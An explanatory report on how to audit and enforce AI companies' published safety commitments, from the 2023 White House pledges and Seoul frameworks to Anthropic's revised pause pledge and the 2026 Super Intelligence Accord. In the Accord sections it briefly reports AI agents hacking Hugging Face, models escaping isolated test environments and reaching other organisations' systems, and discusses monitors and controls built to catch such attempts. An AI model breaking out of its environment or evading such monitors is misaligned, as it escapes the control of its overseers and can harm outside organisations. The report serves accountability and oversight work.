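# Auditing and enforcing AI companies' published safety commitments

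## What AI companies have promised in public since 2023

Since 2023, AI companies have published a growing number of safety promises about how they will test their models, guard them against theft, describe them to the public and, in some cases, hold them back. A published commitment is a public statement by a company that it does, or will do, something to make its AI safer, whether or not any law requires the statement. Governments prompted some of these statements, and companies volunteered others. Many come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These developers made their first major set of commitments to a government in the summer of 2023.

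### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 President Biden convened seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The administration's fact sheet, of which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) is an archive copy, only summarises what they agreed to. The promises themselves are in a longer paper, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and anyone who wants to hold a signatory to its word should work from that one, because the qualifications are there. In plain words, the companies undertook to:

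1. attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), with staff and outside experts, looking at weapons, hacking, self-replication, control of physical systems and bias;
2. work toward sharing information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and disloyal insiders;
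4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. build tools, such as watermarks, that let people tell whether a sound or image came from an AI system;
6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, limits, suitable uses and safety tests;
7. give priority to research on social risks, including bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

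These promises vary a good deal in how firmly they bind a company. The promise to restrict access to model weights to people whose job requires it is fairly definite, but "empowering trust and safety teams", under the seventh heading, is vague. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out in its comment on the announcement that even the testing promise doesn't specify what the tests consist of or who runs them. The firm added that the companies would be red-teaming their models anyway.

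The scope clause limits the promises further. Where a promise mentions particular models, it covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 given as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the promise covers nearly every leading model since then. If the frontier moves with each release, the promise covers only a model more powerful than everything already released, and a company in second place has no obligations under several of the eight headings. The named examples favour the fixed date, though a company's lawyer could argue otherwise. The testing and reporting promises also apply only to public releases, so they don't cover a model that a company runs only for its own staff, though the promise to protect unreleased weights still can.

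Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). They signed a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). It has the same eight headings but covers models more powerful than the best one the signatory itself has produced. That makes more sense for companies behind the frontier, which might never have had to test a model under the July wording. The September text is softer elsewhere. Red-teaming has to cover the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and information sharing has to fit with privacy law and existing contracts.

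Apple became the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), which does not identify which version Apple signed. Nothing in the September 2023 text applies its wording to the first seven companies, so it is safest to hold Google or OpenAI to the July 2023 text and Nvidia or IBM to the September one.

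Both texts use identical wording on duration, saying that the companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. The wording doesn't specify whose regulations count, how much of the list they must cover, or who decides when that has happened. A statute on catastrophic risk, for instance, would overlap with the promise on red-teaming but hardly at all with those on watermarks or bias. A company could then argue that its pledge had partly lapsed while critics argued that it hadn't lapsed at all, and the wording would give little support to either position.

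Neither text provides for checking compliance or penalizing breaches. Beyond the reports on individual models, no signatory agreed to account for its progress, admit an inspector or let anyone else judge its performance. The closest thing to follow-up was the administration's statement, in the July fact sheet, that it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". Officials did present the pledges as a stopgap, writing in the preface to the July text that managing the risk would take "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues called the lack of any mechanism to monitor implementation a key design flaw. They also noted that the pledges survived the later repeal of Biden's executive order on AI, which had built on them.

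In early 2025, Anthropic removed several of the 2023 commitments from its website, apparently without notice, and the watchdog group The Midas Project spotted the change, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, then said the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The 2023 text has no procedure for withdrawing, so the removal did not clearly end the promise, and the company's position was unclear until Clark's statement.

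### Seoul and the safety frameworks

The next large pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, was much more specific about the worst cases. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to it. The White House commitments also have sixteen signatories, but only nine organisations are on both lists: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven in Seoul were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gained further signatories on 7 February 2025, which MLex (2025) identified as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI.

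The signatories' main promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the full text, sets out how a framework should work. The company decides at what point a severe risk would become intolerable and explains how it chose that threshold. It assesses its models, including before deployment, to see how close they are to the threshold, and describes the safeguards that will keep the risk below it. If no safeguard can do that, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

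That last promise is stronger than anything in the 2023 texts, but it rests on thresholds that each company sets for itself, with input from "trusted actors" that may include its home government. A note on definitions adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. This is useful to an auditor, but the note doesn't specify who would do the assessing. The companies also agreed to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and others take part in judging whether they follow their frameworks, but a company can satisfy this by writing that nobody does. The signatories reserved the right to change their approaches, provided they publish the change and their reasons.

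METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had proposed the idea of a framework in 2023, before the summit, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. By the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), twelve companies had published frameworks. All twelve included some measures to limit misuse of a deployed model and some form of accountability. Three lacked the capability thresholds on which the whole Seoul design depends. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Six other signatories (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had published no framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung had published a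 framework for AI that runs on its devices.

AI companies have made newer pledges without formally cancelling the earlier ones. The Seoul text condenses the eight White House practices, and for companies that signed both, it is the more recent and more demanding pledge. Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI never joined it, so the 2023 wording still applies to them. Companies also revise their own frameworks. Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, so the version that METR quoted two months earlier is out of date. Six companies signed the newest joint pledge, the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

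### Four kinds of commitment

The kind of document a promise comes from largely determines who can change it and what would count as breaking it.

The July 2023 text is a joint pledge to a government. Every signatory accepts the same wording, which makes companies easy to compare. But that wording has to be acceptable to firms with quite different businesses. Wang and colleagues give the example of securing model weights, which companies that largely do not develop models promised alongside those that do.

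A company's own framework can be more exact, because only that company has to follow it. For example, the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted by METR, promises not to deploy models that reach a "High" capability threshold "until the associated risks that they pose ...". For biology, "High" means that the model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. This is much more specific than a promise to test for biological risk, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, decides what is sufficient, and can revise the document.

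Other commitments are statements about present practice. Anthropic states on a public page, last updated on 23 July 2026, that it protects its models with "two-party controls", access checks for each user and multifactor authentication. (Two-party control generally means that no one person can act alone.) The safety reports that companies publish with new models, often called system cards, contain many similar statements about which tests the company ran, what the results were and which safeguards are switched on. Such a statement is true or false on the day the company makes it, whatever the company intended. But it doesn't commit the company to continuing the practice. A company that later stops has broken no promise, although the statement becomes false if it stays on the website.

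Finally, companies make some promises to comply with a law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet that requirement. It also keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy, which may go beyond the law or differ from it. The two documents cover overlapping subjects, sometimes in similar language, but have different legal standing, so anyone who complains that Anthropic has broken "its safety policy" needs to say which document they mean.

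### Checking, duty and enforcement

How much an outsider can rely on a promise depends on who has promised to check that the company keeps it, who is legally required to check, and who can impose a consequence if the company breaks it.

A promise to check compliance, a duty to audit and a power to enforce are different things. A promise to check is another published commitment. Under the 2026 Accord, for example, companies have agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the Accord is not a law and sets up no government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A duty to audit is a legal requirement that a named party check compliance or have it checked. Enforcement is the power to impose a consequence, such as a fine or a court order, and an authority can hold that power without having to look for breaches. The words "comply with" in the Californian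 statute place a duty on the developer, but placing a duty on a checker requires a further provision.

The 2023 White House text names nobody in answer to any of the three questions. The signatories are still not immune, because laws against misleading the public apply to companies' statements in general, whether or not a statement specifies a penalty.

Checks also vary greatly in strength. A company's own people carry out internal checks. Anthropic, for instance, has a channel for employees to anonymously report possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Insiders can see more than anyone else, but they work for the company they are checking.

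An audit is a check of a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, by someone who sees non-public evidence and reports a conclusion. An external auditor comes from outside the company, though the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Much outside scrutiny lacks one part of the definition of an audit. For example, experts who red-team a model are testing the model, and may learn nothing about whether its developer kept its promises. Anthropic holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the certificate does not by itself establish that Anthropic did what its own framework requires, because the standard is ISO's.

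Outside scoring means grading a company's conduct from public information alone, without its cooperation. Wang and colleagues did this for the sixteen White House signatories. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%. A zero means they found no adequate public documentation, which does not show that the company broke its promise. Only the promise on public reporting committed the companies to publish such evidence, so a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets the same security score as a company with no security. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the quality of the twelve frameworks published after Seoul, not whether the companies followed them.

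## Turning a promise into something that can be checked

To check whether a company has kept a promise, people need to know what would count as breaking it. Safety documents often leave this unclear. For example, a sentence may have a firm verb and a precise deadline but apply only if the company itself declares that certain circumstances exist. It helps to ask the same seven questions about every sentence, working from a saved and dated copy because the wording may change.

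1. Who acts? The sentence should commit the company, not developers in general. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a table with the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in the next. The recommendations are stricter, but Anthropic has not promised to follow them alone.
2. What will they do? "Publish", "commission" and "delay" describe acts that either happen or don't. "Strive", "explore" and "work toward" describe effort, and almost any amount of effort will satisfy them.
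3. What triggers the duty? Some promises always apply, and others apply only after a certain event or finding.
4. By when? Without a deadline, a company can be late indefinitely and never break its word.
5. What evidence would show that it happened, and who holds that evidence? Anyone can look up a published report. Test results and access logs stay inside the company unless it releases them, so checking a promise about them takes an auditor or an insider.
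6. What does the company get to decide? "May", "as appropriate" and "if we determine" all leave the decision with the company. So do words like "adequate" and "significant" if nobody has defined them.
7. How can the company change the text? The reader needs to know who approves a change, and whether the company has to announce it, explain it and keep the old version available.

Where the text gives no answer, it's worth writing that down, because later arguments are often about the gap.

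### Three promises taken apart

In the July 2023 White House text, seven companies promised reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Anthropic's current policy says, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months", which is a public assessment of its safeguards and the dangers of its models. According to Business Standard, the signatories of the 2026 White House Accord agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The signed text may contain definitions or limits that this press summary leaves out, so the last column of the table is provisional.

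| Question | White House text: model reports | Anthropic: Risk Reports | Accord: outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Each signatory | Anthropic | Each signatory |
| What act? | Publish a report on listed topics | Publish a report on listed topics | Work with an auditor or evaluator |
| What trigger? | Public release of a "significant" new model within scope | None, the duty recurs | None reported |
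| By when? | No deadline | Every three to six months | None reported |
| What evidence? | The report | The report and its date | A contract, or the auditor's findings if published |
| What discretion? | Which models are significant, which dangerous findings to withhold | What to redact, which internal models to include | Apparently the choice of auditor, the scope and the access |
| How can it change? | No procedure | The board approves, and Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it takes effect | None reported |

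Under the White House promise, an outsider can check whether a report exists and whether it covers the listed topics. It is harder to show that a particular release needed a report, because the text does not define "significant" and the scope clause is open to dispute. A company can also leave out findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. That exception is sensible, but it means an outsider can't tell whether the company withheld a result or nobody ran the test.

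Readers can easily check whether Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on time, and fairly easily check whether the reports contain what it promised. Anthropic undertakes to describe the threats it considered, its test results and its safeguards, and to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also has to disclose each redaction, so readers know where something is missing, but they can't check whether the assessment is right. The reports cover every publicly deployed model, but they cover internal models only if Anthropic has determined that these could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report. If Anthropic gets that wrong, outsiders won't be able to see that a model was left out.

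Very little of the Accord's promise, as reported, can be tested. "Working with" an auditor or evaluator could mean a full audit of the company's practices or a week of red-teaming on one model. A checkable version might read: "By 30 June each year, the company will publish a report by an auditor with no financial interest in the company. The report will state whether the company followed its safety framework in the previous calendar year and list any evidence the auditor requested but did not receive." This example answers most of the seven questions, and a company that missed the date or withheld the report would clearly have broken the promise.

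A statement can also be easy to check without being a firm promise. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company calls "not hard commitments". One goal, set on 19 February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. The method was meant to find as many weaknesses in Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to look for them. The target date was 1 January 2027, and the evidence was to be a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the goal on 6 October 2026, and it keeps the original wording next to the result. Anthropic judged its own success, so this is not an audit, but the goal is specific enough for an auditor to check, unlike the Accord's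 promise as reported.

### What companies promise about audits

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI have read company frameworks in a similar way but on a much larger scale. The 2026 revision of their study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scores the twelve post-Seoul frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

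Each criterion has a checklist. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% if it addresses it partially, 50% for moderate detail, 75% for substantial detail and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A commitment that says "we will" scores higher than one that says "we may". Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two more checked the results for consistency. The team published the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can examine any they disagree with.

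The overall scores were low. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, the median was 18% and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best existing wording on every criterion would have scored 54%. Companies could therefore write much better frameworks using promises that at least one of them has already made.

One criterion covers external audits and reviews. Eight companies' scores show how much the promises differ:

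| Company | Score | What the framework promised |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | Annual external audits of compliance with the framework, plus outside advice on capabilities and safeguards |
| Anthropic | 75% | A third-party review of procedural compliance about once a year |
| OpenAI | 50% | Outside validation of security controls and outside stress tests of safeguards, but no audit of whether it follows the framework |
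| Cohere | 25% | Independent attempts to break into its systems, and red-teaming with outsiders |
| Microsoft | 10% | A remark on the value of learning from external review |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | Possible use of outside expertise |
| Meta | 10% | Possible use of outside expertise |
| xAI | 10% | Possible use of outside expertise, with levels of access for reviewers |

These scores rate only the wording of the commitments, so G42's 90% does not mean that an audit took place or that the auditor was competent. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a poorly chosen auditor. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. That connection is relevant because G42 scored highest, although its promise of annual audits is firm enough that a high score isn't surprising. Promises of internal audit were rarer, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored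 zero for them.

Anthropic's 75% needs explaining, because the company limits its review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In their glossary, Stelling and colleagues distinguish three things an audit can assess: whether the company followed its framework, whether its safeguards work, and whether it identified the risks correctly. A procedural review covers the first.

Under the policy, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report and ask colleagues for criticism. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it. The report goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. A reviewer could confirm every step and give the company a clean result without having any reason to check whether the report badly underestimates how easily a user could get round the biological weapons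 filter.

Procedural reviews are still useful because skipping a step is a common way to break a promise, and it is usually easier to establish whether a step took place than whether a risk is acceptable. But the public may take "independent review found compliance" to mean that the safeguards work.

Anthropic does provide for a more thorough check, in which an outside reviewer of a Risk Report is supposed to comment on the strength of the analysis and state any disagreement with its main claims. But Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if the Trust requests it, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions for themselves. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. In all other cases, the company promises only to "work toward"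 such reviews.

### Which of the scores are out of date

Anthropic's scores are out of date, because Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The clause on procedural reviews still has the same limit, so its 75% remains a reasonable guide. The 50% for promising to halt development no longer applies, since the company has withdrawn that promise. The zero for letting outside evaluators write their reports independently also needs reassessing. Under version 3.4, reviewers of Risk Reports must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to publish their concerns, including concerns about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

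Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, and the researchers rescored them using the September and August 2025 texts, respectively. The scores for G42, OpenAI, Cohere, Microsoft and Meta also describe documents from the period of the study. Citing any of these scores as an account of a company's policy in December 2026 requires first comparing the audit clause with the text now in force.

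### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The best-known revision of a safety framework concerns Anthropic's promise to pause development and deployment. In the first version of its policy, in 2023, the company committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, it said it was keeping its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

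By version 2.2, the pledge had an exception. If another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protections, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", reasoning that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the unilateral pledge. The company's main reason, given in the introduction to the current version, is that the danger to the public depends on what all the leading developers do. If one pauses to improve its safeguards while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence events. A pause by one company could therefore make the world less safe.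 Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that listing specific controls for future models in advance was too rigid.

The old policy already had an exception for careless rivals, so this argument, though serious, explains less of the change than it seems to. The new policy changes the default. Anthropic previously had to pause unless it could justify relying on the exception, whereas it now promises to delay only in listed circumstances. A defender of the new policy could reply that it is more honest, since a pledge a company expects to set aside under pressure gives the public false comfort.

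Stelling and colleagues raise a broader objection to safety standards that depend on competitors. If companies measure themselves against each other, one company that lowers its standards lowers the baseline for everyone, and some researchers fear that the whole industry could drift downwards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has raised the opposite concern, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. Both concerns are reasonable, and a company can't resolve the conflict between them by redrafting its own policy. Stelling and colleagues do give Anthropic credit for publishing extensive reasons.

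Anthropic's remaining promises to delay cover two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then match their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.

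Neither promise covers a close race against careless competitors, when the original pledge would have mattered most. Both also depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals, and the company admits that it often won't know enough to tell whether the promises apply. If it goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report, and Anthropic must explain how it compared itself with its competitors. Those duties are easier to test than the promises to delay. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but outsiders couldn't test that.

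The company has since paused without any such pledge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) reports that Amodei described the six-week training delay as proactive, not a response to a particular danger. He also called the delays costly, although *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence of what a longer pause would cost.

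This shows that a company may pause without having promised to. But nobody outside Anthropic could have insisted on the pause, and nobody could cite the policy to object if the company ended it early. In the announcement, Anthropic does make a fairly specific new promise to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones, but the records that would prove it had waited are inside the company.

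### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 addresses the same problem. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own required safeguards in that area, which in practice means lowering them. To do so, it must confirm that the situation has arisen, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

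An outsider can test the public acknowledgement most easily. If evidence emerged that OpenAI had relied on the clause without saying so, it would show that the company had broken its own rule. OpenAI itself judges the overall risk. Comparing its safeguards with the other developer's requires information about both, and neither company is likely to publish all of it.

Stelling and colleagues found this kind of clause in the version of OpenAI's framework that they scored. The clause may no longer be in the framework as of December 2026, so anyone who wants to rely on it, or criticise OpenAI for it, should first check the current version. The idea has spread to Google DeepMind, which added a provision to the September 2025 version of its framework for considering its models' extra risk relative to competitors when deciding whether to deploy them.

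### Whether a promise binds if its maker can rewrite it

A company that can rewrite its promise must still meet the current text until it changes it, and a later version doesn't excuse an earlier breach. A reviewer therefore needs the date of each version. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so a review of that year would have to apply different wording to different months.

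Such a promise is much weaker as a guarantee about the future, because a company can remove a limit just as it becomes inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds and that the company's Grok 4 model exceeded the ones for hacking. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. xAI may have had a good reason, such as finding that the thresholds were poorly designed, but it gave no clear justification for the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

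Small changes of wording can also make a promise harder to check. In the same revision, xAI replaced a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" with a statement that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for AI research partly as doubling the rate of progress seen in 2020–2024, but the next version referred only to "historical rates". An auditor could try to measure the old threshold, but would have to ask Google DeepMind what the new one meant before trying to measure it.

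Some revisions are improvements. Anthropic originally promised comprehensive tests every three months, then found that its teams were putting frequency ahead of better testing, and moved to a six-month interval in 2024. A ban on revision would have kept the worse practice in place. Outsiders need a way to tell whether a revision improves a commitment or weakens it, and promises about how a company will revise its commitments can help with that.

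Advance notice gives employees, researchers and officials time to object before a change takes effect. Anthropic promises very little notice, since it can publish a new version of its policy on the day that version takes effect. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic explained that it considered misuse by large numbers of users a more likely danger than theft by a few employees. The explanation may well be right, but outsiders had about a week to examine it before the release.

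When a company publishes its reasons for changing a commitment, outsiders can test those reasons later. Anthropic justified dropping its pause pledge by pointing to how competitors might behave, so critics can now check whether competitors did behave that way. The Seoul signatories promised to publish their reasons for changes, and California law now requires the largest developers to do so in some cases.

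A fixed review date separates the decision to change the rules from the decision to release a particular model. Microsoft, for instance, has committed to reviews every six months. If a company normally revises its framework in January and July, a change in the week before a launch stands out and needs an explanation. A company could go further and promise never to apply a weaker rule to a model it has already started testing. It could still weaken the rules for future models, but it could no longer relax a test to pass a model that had already failed it.

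## Who must check a voluntary pledge

A pledge can be precise enough to check and still go unchecked, because checking takes time, access and motivation. If a pledge has no legal force, nobody has to check it unless they have separately agreed to. Nobody had agreed to check the 2023 White House commitments. The White House Accord of September 2026 assigns the work to the companies' own staff, an outside auditor and a committee of directors, but lets the companies decide how the checking is done.

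### The possible checkers

The company itself has all the records. It also has a reason to check whether its public statements are true, since laws against misleading the public apply to them. But promising to do something does not commit a company to checking afterwards that it did. A company that signed in 2023 would not have broken any of the eight headings by never comparing its conduct with them.

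The board of directors can order a check and make managers answer for the result. Directors owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders, so they have a reason to look into a pledge if breaking it could bring lawsuits or drive away customers. That reason is weaker when a breach would mostly hurt other people. The 2023 text also gives boards no task. Investors may not know what a board does about AI. In 2025, a committee advising the US Securities and Exchange Commission recommended requiring companies to disclose how their boards oversee their use of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis.

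An outside auditor has to check only what its contract covers. A firm hired to test whether a model can write malware has no duty to check whether the company published its model reports, and may not be free to tell anyone if it notices that they are missing. In 2023 no company promised to hire an auditor. The red-teaming promise mentioned outside experts, but their role was to test models.

The White House received the 2023 pledges but undertook only to remind the companies of them. *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year* reports that a year later White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson said officials were "grateful for the progress leading companies have made", although the companies had never agreed to report their progress. The Trump administration's executive order of June 2026 asks developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to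 30 days before release, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Companies can decline, and the order expressly creates no power to require a licence. Even when a company agrees, the testing shows what its model can do and doesn't establish whether the company has kept its promises.

Fellow signatories have the expertise to judge one another's work and a commercial interest in catching a rival that falls short. But the 2023 text gives them no right to see each other's records, and few companies would willingly show a competitor how their security works. A company's lawyers might also worry that inspections by rivals would create antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring point out that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development.

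Researchers and campaigners have no duty to check anything, yet they did much of the public checking of the 2023 pledges. Wang and colleagues graded all sixteen signatories, and The Midas Project noticed when Anthropic removed some of its commitments from its website. They worked from public material, and no signatory had to answer their questions. They also choose their own subjects, so a pledge can go unchecked if nobody has the money or interest to check it.

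### What the Accord commits companies to

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI had hacked the technology company Hugging Face, and in September several industry leaders had called for slower development.

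All but xAI of the six companies had also signed the 2023 commitments. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Amazon's founder, Microsoft's chief executive and two Palantir executives came to the White House meeting but did not sign. Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir had all made the 2023 commitments.

The document is a single page, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* both reproduce most of its wording. Each company agrees to put in place four "layers of controls and audits":

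1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (roughly, what they can do and whether they behave as their developers want) in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The controls must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** The team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
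3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** The company works with an independent outsider, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. **An independent board committee.** The committee oversees the people who run the controls and the internal and external auditors, receives their reports, and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They added that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that their companies are committed to the steps whether or not a law requires them.

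The Accord covers training as well as deployment. The 2023 promises on testing and reporting applied only to public releases, so they did not cover the period before release, when some of the recent incidents occurred. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's models escaped from isolated environments during cybersecurity evaluations, and that Anthropic's models reached other organisations' systems during tests.

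The signed wording is also more definite than the summary in the previous section's table. It requires the outsider to assess whether the controls work, and a week of red-teaming on one model would cover only part of that assessment.

However, "as intended" is a weak test, because the company decides what its controls are intended to do. If it built a monitor to catch half of its models' attempts to break into other systems, and the monitor caught half, an auditor could truthfully report that it was operating as intended. The company promises "robust" controls, but the auditor's task, as worded, does not include judging whether they are robust.

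The auditor's task is also limited to those controls. The Accord does not require the auditor to check whether a company followed its own safety framework, kept its 2023 commitments or told the truth in a system card. A company could pass its audit in the same month that it broke its published rule on when to delay a release. Readers therefore need to know which promises an audit covered to interpret a claim that a signatory "passed an independent safety audit".

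### The federal task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Crowell & Moring list four leaders: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the Department of War; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so their report is due in the first half of February 2027.

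The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The next day Clayton told CNBC that the group had set out "a protocol and path for making sure those Accords are implemented" (quoted in RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, 2026). The task force has thus taken on some responsibility for following up, which the Biden White House never did in any organised way. But following up falls short of auditing, and Clayton's statement gives the task force no power to demand a company's records.

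The follow-up produced dates on 3 December, when task force members met representatives of the signatories. The broadcaster CNA reports these terms from the White House's statement:

| Deadline | What the companies are to do | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | "Agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | "Agreed" |
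| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "Committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord | "Will aim to" |

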